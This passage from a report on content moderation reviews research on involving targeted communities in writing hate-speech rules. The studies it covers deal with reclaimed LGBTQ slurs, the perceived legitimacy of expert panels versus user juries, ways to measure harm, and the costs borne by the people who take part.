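Marra and colleagues studied reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in Italian through a focus group, followed by an online survey. Respondents judged whether the speaker of an example sentence seemed to belong to the community and whether the sentence was offensive or hateful. They also said whether a word was reclaimed, why they thought so, and whether they used it in a similar way. Later questions covered who may legitimately use such words and which reclaimed words the researchers had missed.

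Consulting targeted communities first could reveal flaws in a labelling form before it is used on thousands of posts. In *Social Bias Frames*, for instance, workers who found a reclaimed slur harmless never reached the question about whether its author belonged to the targeted group. A gay participant in a preliminary focus group might well have noticed this. The survey also had separate questions about offence and hate, as Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend.

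Marra's study of gender stereotypes also involved the annotators. They labelled one set of Italian tweets about two ship's captains, Carola Rackete and Francesco Schettino, and then discussed the task with the researchers. The researchers revised the categories and guidelines before the annotators labelled a second set and answered a questionnaire about the process.

This is more influence than annotators usually have, but it does not make them representative of the people the tweets are about. The survey on slurs probably has a similar limit, since people shared the form with others and chose whether to answer. The thesis studies annotation, not platform policy, so a platform would still have to test whether moderators make fewer mistakes when they use the resulting categories.

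### Experts, juries and legitimacy

Even accurate moderation decisions may fail if users reject the authority behind them. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested whether giving ordinary users a role makes moderation seem more legitimate, in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They expected juries of users to do best because they are independent of the platform and represent the public.

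The participants were 93 American Facebook users on Mechanical Turk. Each saw four real posts about divisive subjects, each with a decision to remove the post or leave it up. The researchers had invented the decisions and matched them with the posts at random, but attributed one to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to an expert panel and one to a jury of users. Participants rated how satisfied they were with each decision, how much they trusted the process, how fair they considered it and how much they wanted Facebook to use it. The ratings added up to a score between 5 and 25.

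Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. Juries did not differ significantly from algorithms or contractors. At the end, participants also picked the most and least trustworthy and impartial processes:

| | Most trusted | Least trusted | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
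| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

More than a third of the participants considered juries the least impartial process. This counts against the assumption that people accept decisions more readily just because other users made them.

Participants' agreement with the outcome mattered even more than the process. Each step up in agreement added about 1.9 points to the score, slightly more than the gap between expert panels and algorithms. The effect may be smaller in everyday moderation, because Pan and colleagues deliberately chose posts that divided people. But rules about borderline hate speech are likely to divide people too. If a targeted group helped write a rule that led to more removals, people who wanted the posts to stay up might consider the process illegitimate even if the platform had run it carefully.

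The experiment provides less evidence about targeted groups than about users in general. The juries consisted of unspecified Facebook users, and participants judged decisions about single posts, not ways of writing rules. Only 3% of participants, about three people, were Black. Black users might trust a panel of Black jurors more than an expert panel, while other users might trust it less. Pan and colleagues' results also don't show whether users would regard group members with relevant knowledge as experts or as jurors.

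### Do people suffer less harm?

A platform could write more complete rules, remove fewer harmless posts and win its users' approval without making anyone safer. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that it "remains to be seen" whether rules developed with communities reduce harm more than rules developers write themselves. Pan and colleagues did not measure harm, and neither the Board's decisions nor Lauwerends's account of Blacksky compares what people experienced before and after a change.

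*Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled since 2025, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Meta loosened its rules in January of that year. The increase suggests that rules can affect how much abuse people see, although political events or changes in who uses Facebook could also have contributed. It does not show that it matters who writes the rules.

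The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X's Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026) reports that X applied its own policies inconsistently to anti-Muslim posts. Muslim users could help X write a better policy and still see little benefit if moderators kept leaving up posts that broke it.

Researchers could test the wording of rules separately from their enforcement. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg uses an AI model to apply 29 versions of nine platforms' hate speech rules to the same statements, so any change in verdict between versions comes from the change in the rules. A similar comparison between community-written and staff-written rules could show which posts each set would remove. Karg stresses that the results concern written rules and not what platforms do, so the comparison would provide evidence about coverage and wrongful removals but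 not about harm.

Measuring the effect on harm would take a randomised trial on a working platform, with the same kinds of outcome as a trial of classifiers. Assigning individual users to different rules would be difficult because people in the same discussion see and answer the same posts. The platform could instead randomly choose some discussion groups to receive rules written with targeted communities. The other groups should receive new rules written by staff, since otherwise any improvement might come from updating old rules.

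Such a trial needs many discussion groups, not just many people, because members of the same group have similar experiences. With *m* people in each group and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the sample size needed grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 200 people per group and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 5. A trial with 20,000 people in 100 groups would be about as informative as one with 4,000 unrelated people.

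### What participation costs the participants

Any reduction in harm has to be weighed against the harm to participants. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report by the civil society organisation ECNL, describes human moderation as often psychologically harmful. Members of a targeted group who review abuse for a platform may have to read attacks on themselves for hours. Bergman and colleagues used content warnings, made every question about the chatbot's replies optional and left out the worst material. They accept that this probably created gaps in the rules. A platform could reduce these gaps by asking participants to describe serious abuse they already know about, without showing them new examples, though recalling it may also be distressing.

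STELA paid its 44 participants $75 an hour for two hours each, a total of $6,600. By contrast, Pan and colleagues cite an estimate that workers on Mechanical Turk earned a median of $1.77 an hour and an average of $3.13. A company that can afford to train a language model can afford STELA's rate for a few dozen people, but paying that rate for hundreds of thousands of labels would be a much larger expense. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) warns that participation can become exploitative without proper pay, careful intentions or a long-term relationship, so it recommends compensating participants and treating them as more than a source of data.

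Participants may also spend their time on advice that a company is free to ignore. Meta must follow the Board's decisions about individual posts but not its recommendations. It must still respond to the Board, which is why its reasons for refusing the Arabic translation are public. Meta describes no similar duty to the civil society groups it consults about slurs. The Board can also end up responding to changes that Meta has already made. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*, the Board called on Meta to examine how the January 2025 changes affected human rights after they had taken effect.

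Giving communities the final decision would solve this problem, but they might choose rules that conflict with human rights or legal standards. Bergman and colleagues' experts found tensions between such standards and some of the participants' preferences. A platform could reserve the right to reject such rules but promise to explain its reasons publicly. Participants would then know, before agreeing to take part, how much influence they would have.

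Small communities bear an additional burden because there are fewer people to ask. Suppose a platform holds two sessions a year on each of ten policies, with five people from the community in each session, for a total of 100 places. If only 20 members are willing to take part, each will have to attend five times a year, and other companies may be asking the same people. Companies could share their findings to reduce the number of requests, but a rule made for one product does not always suit another. Latino participants may want a chatbot never to use a certain word, while Latino users may want to be free to discuss, quote or reclaim it on social media.
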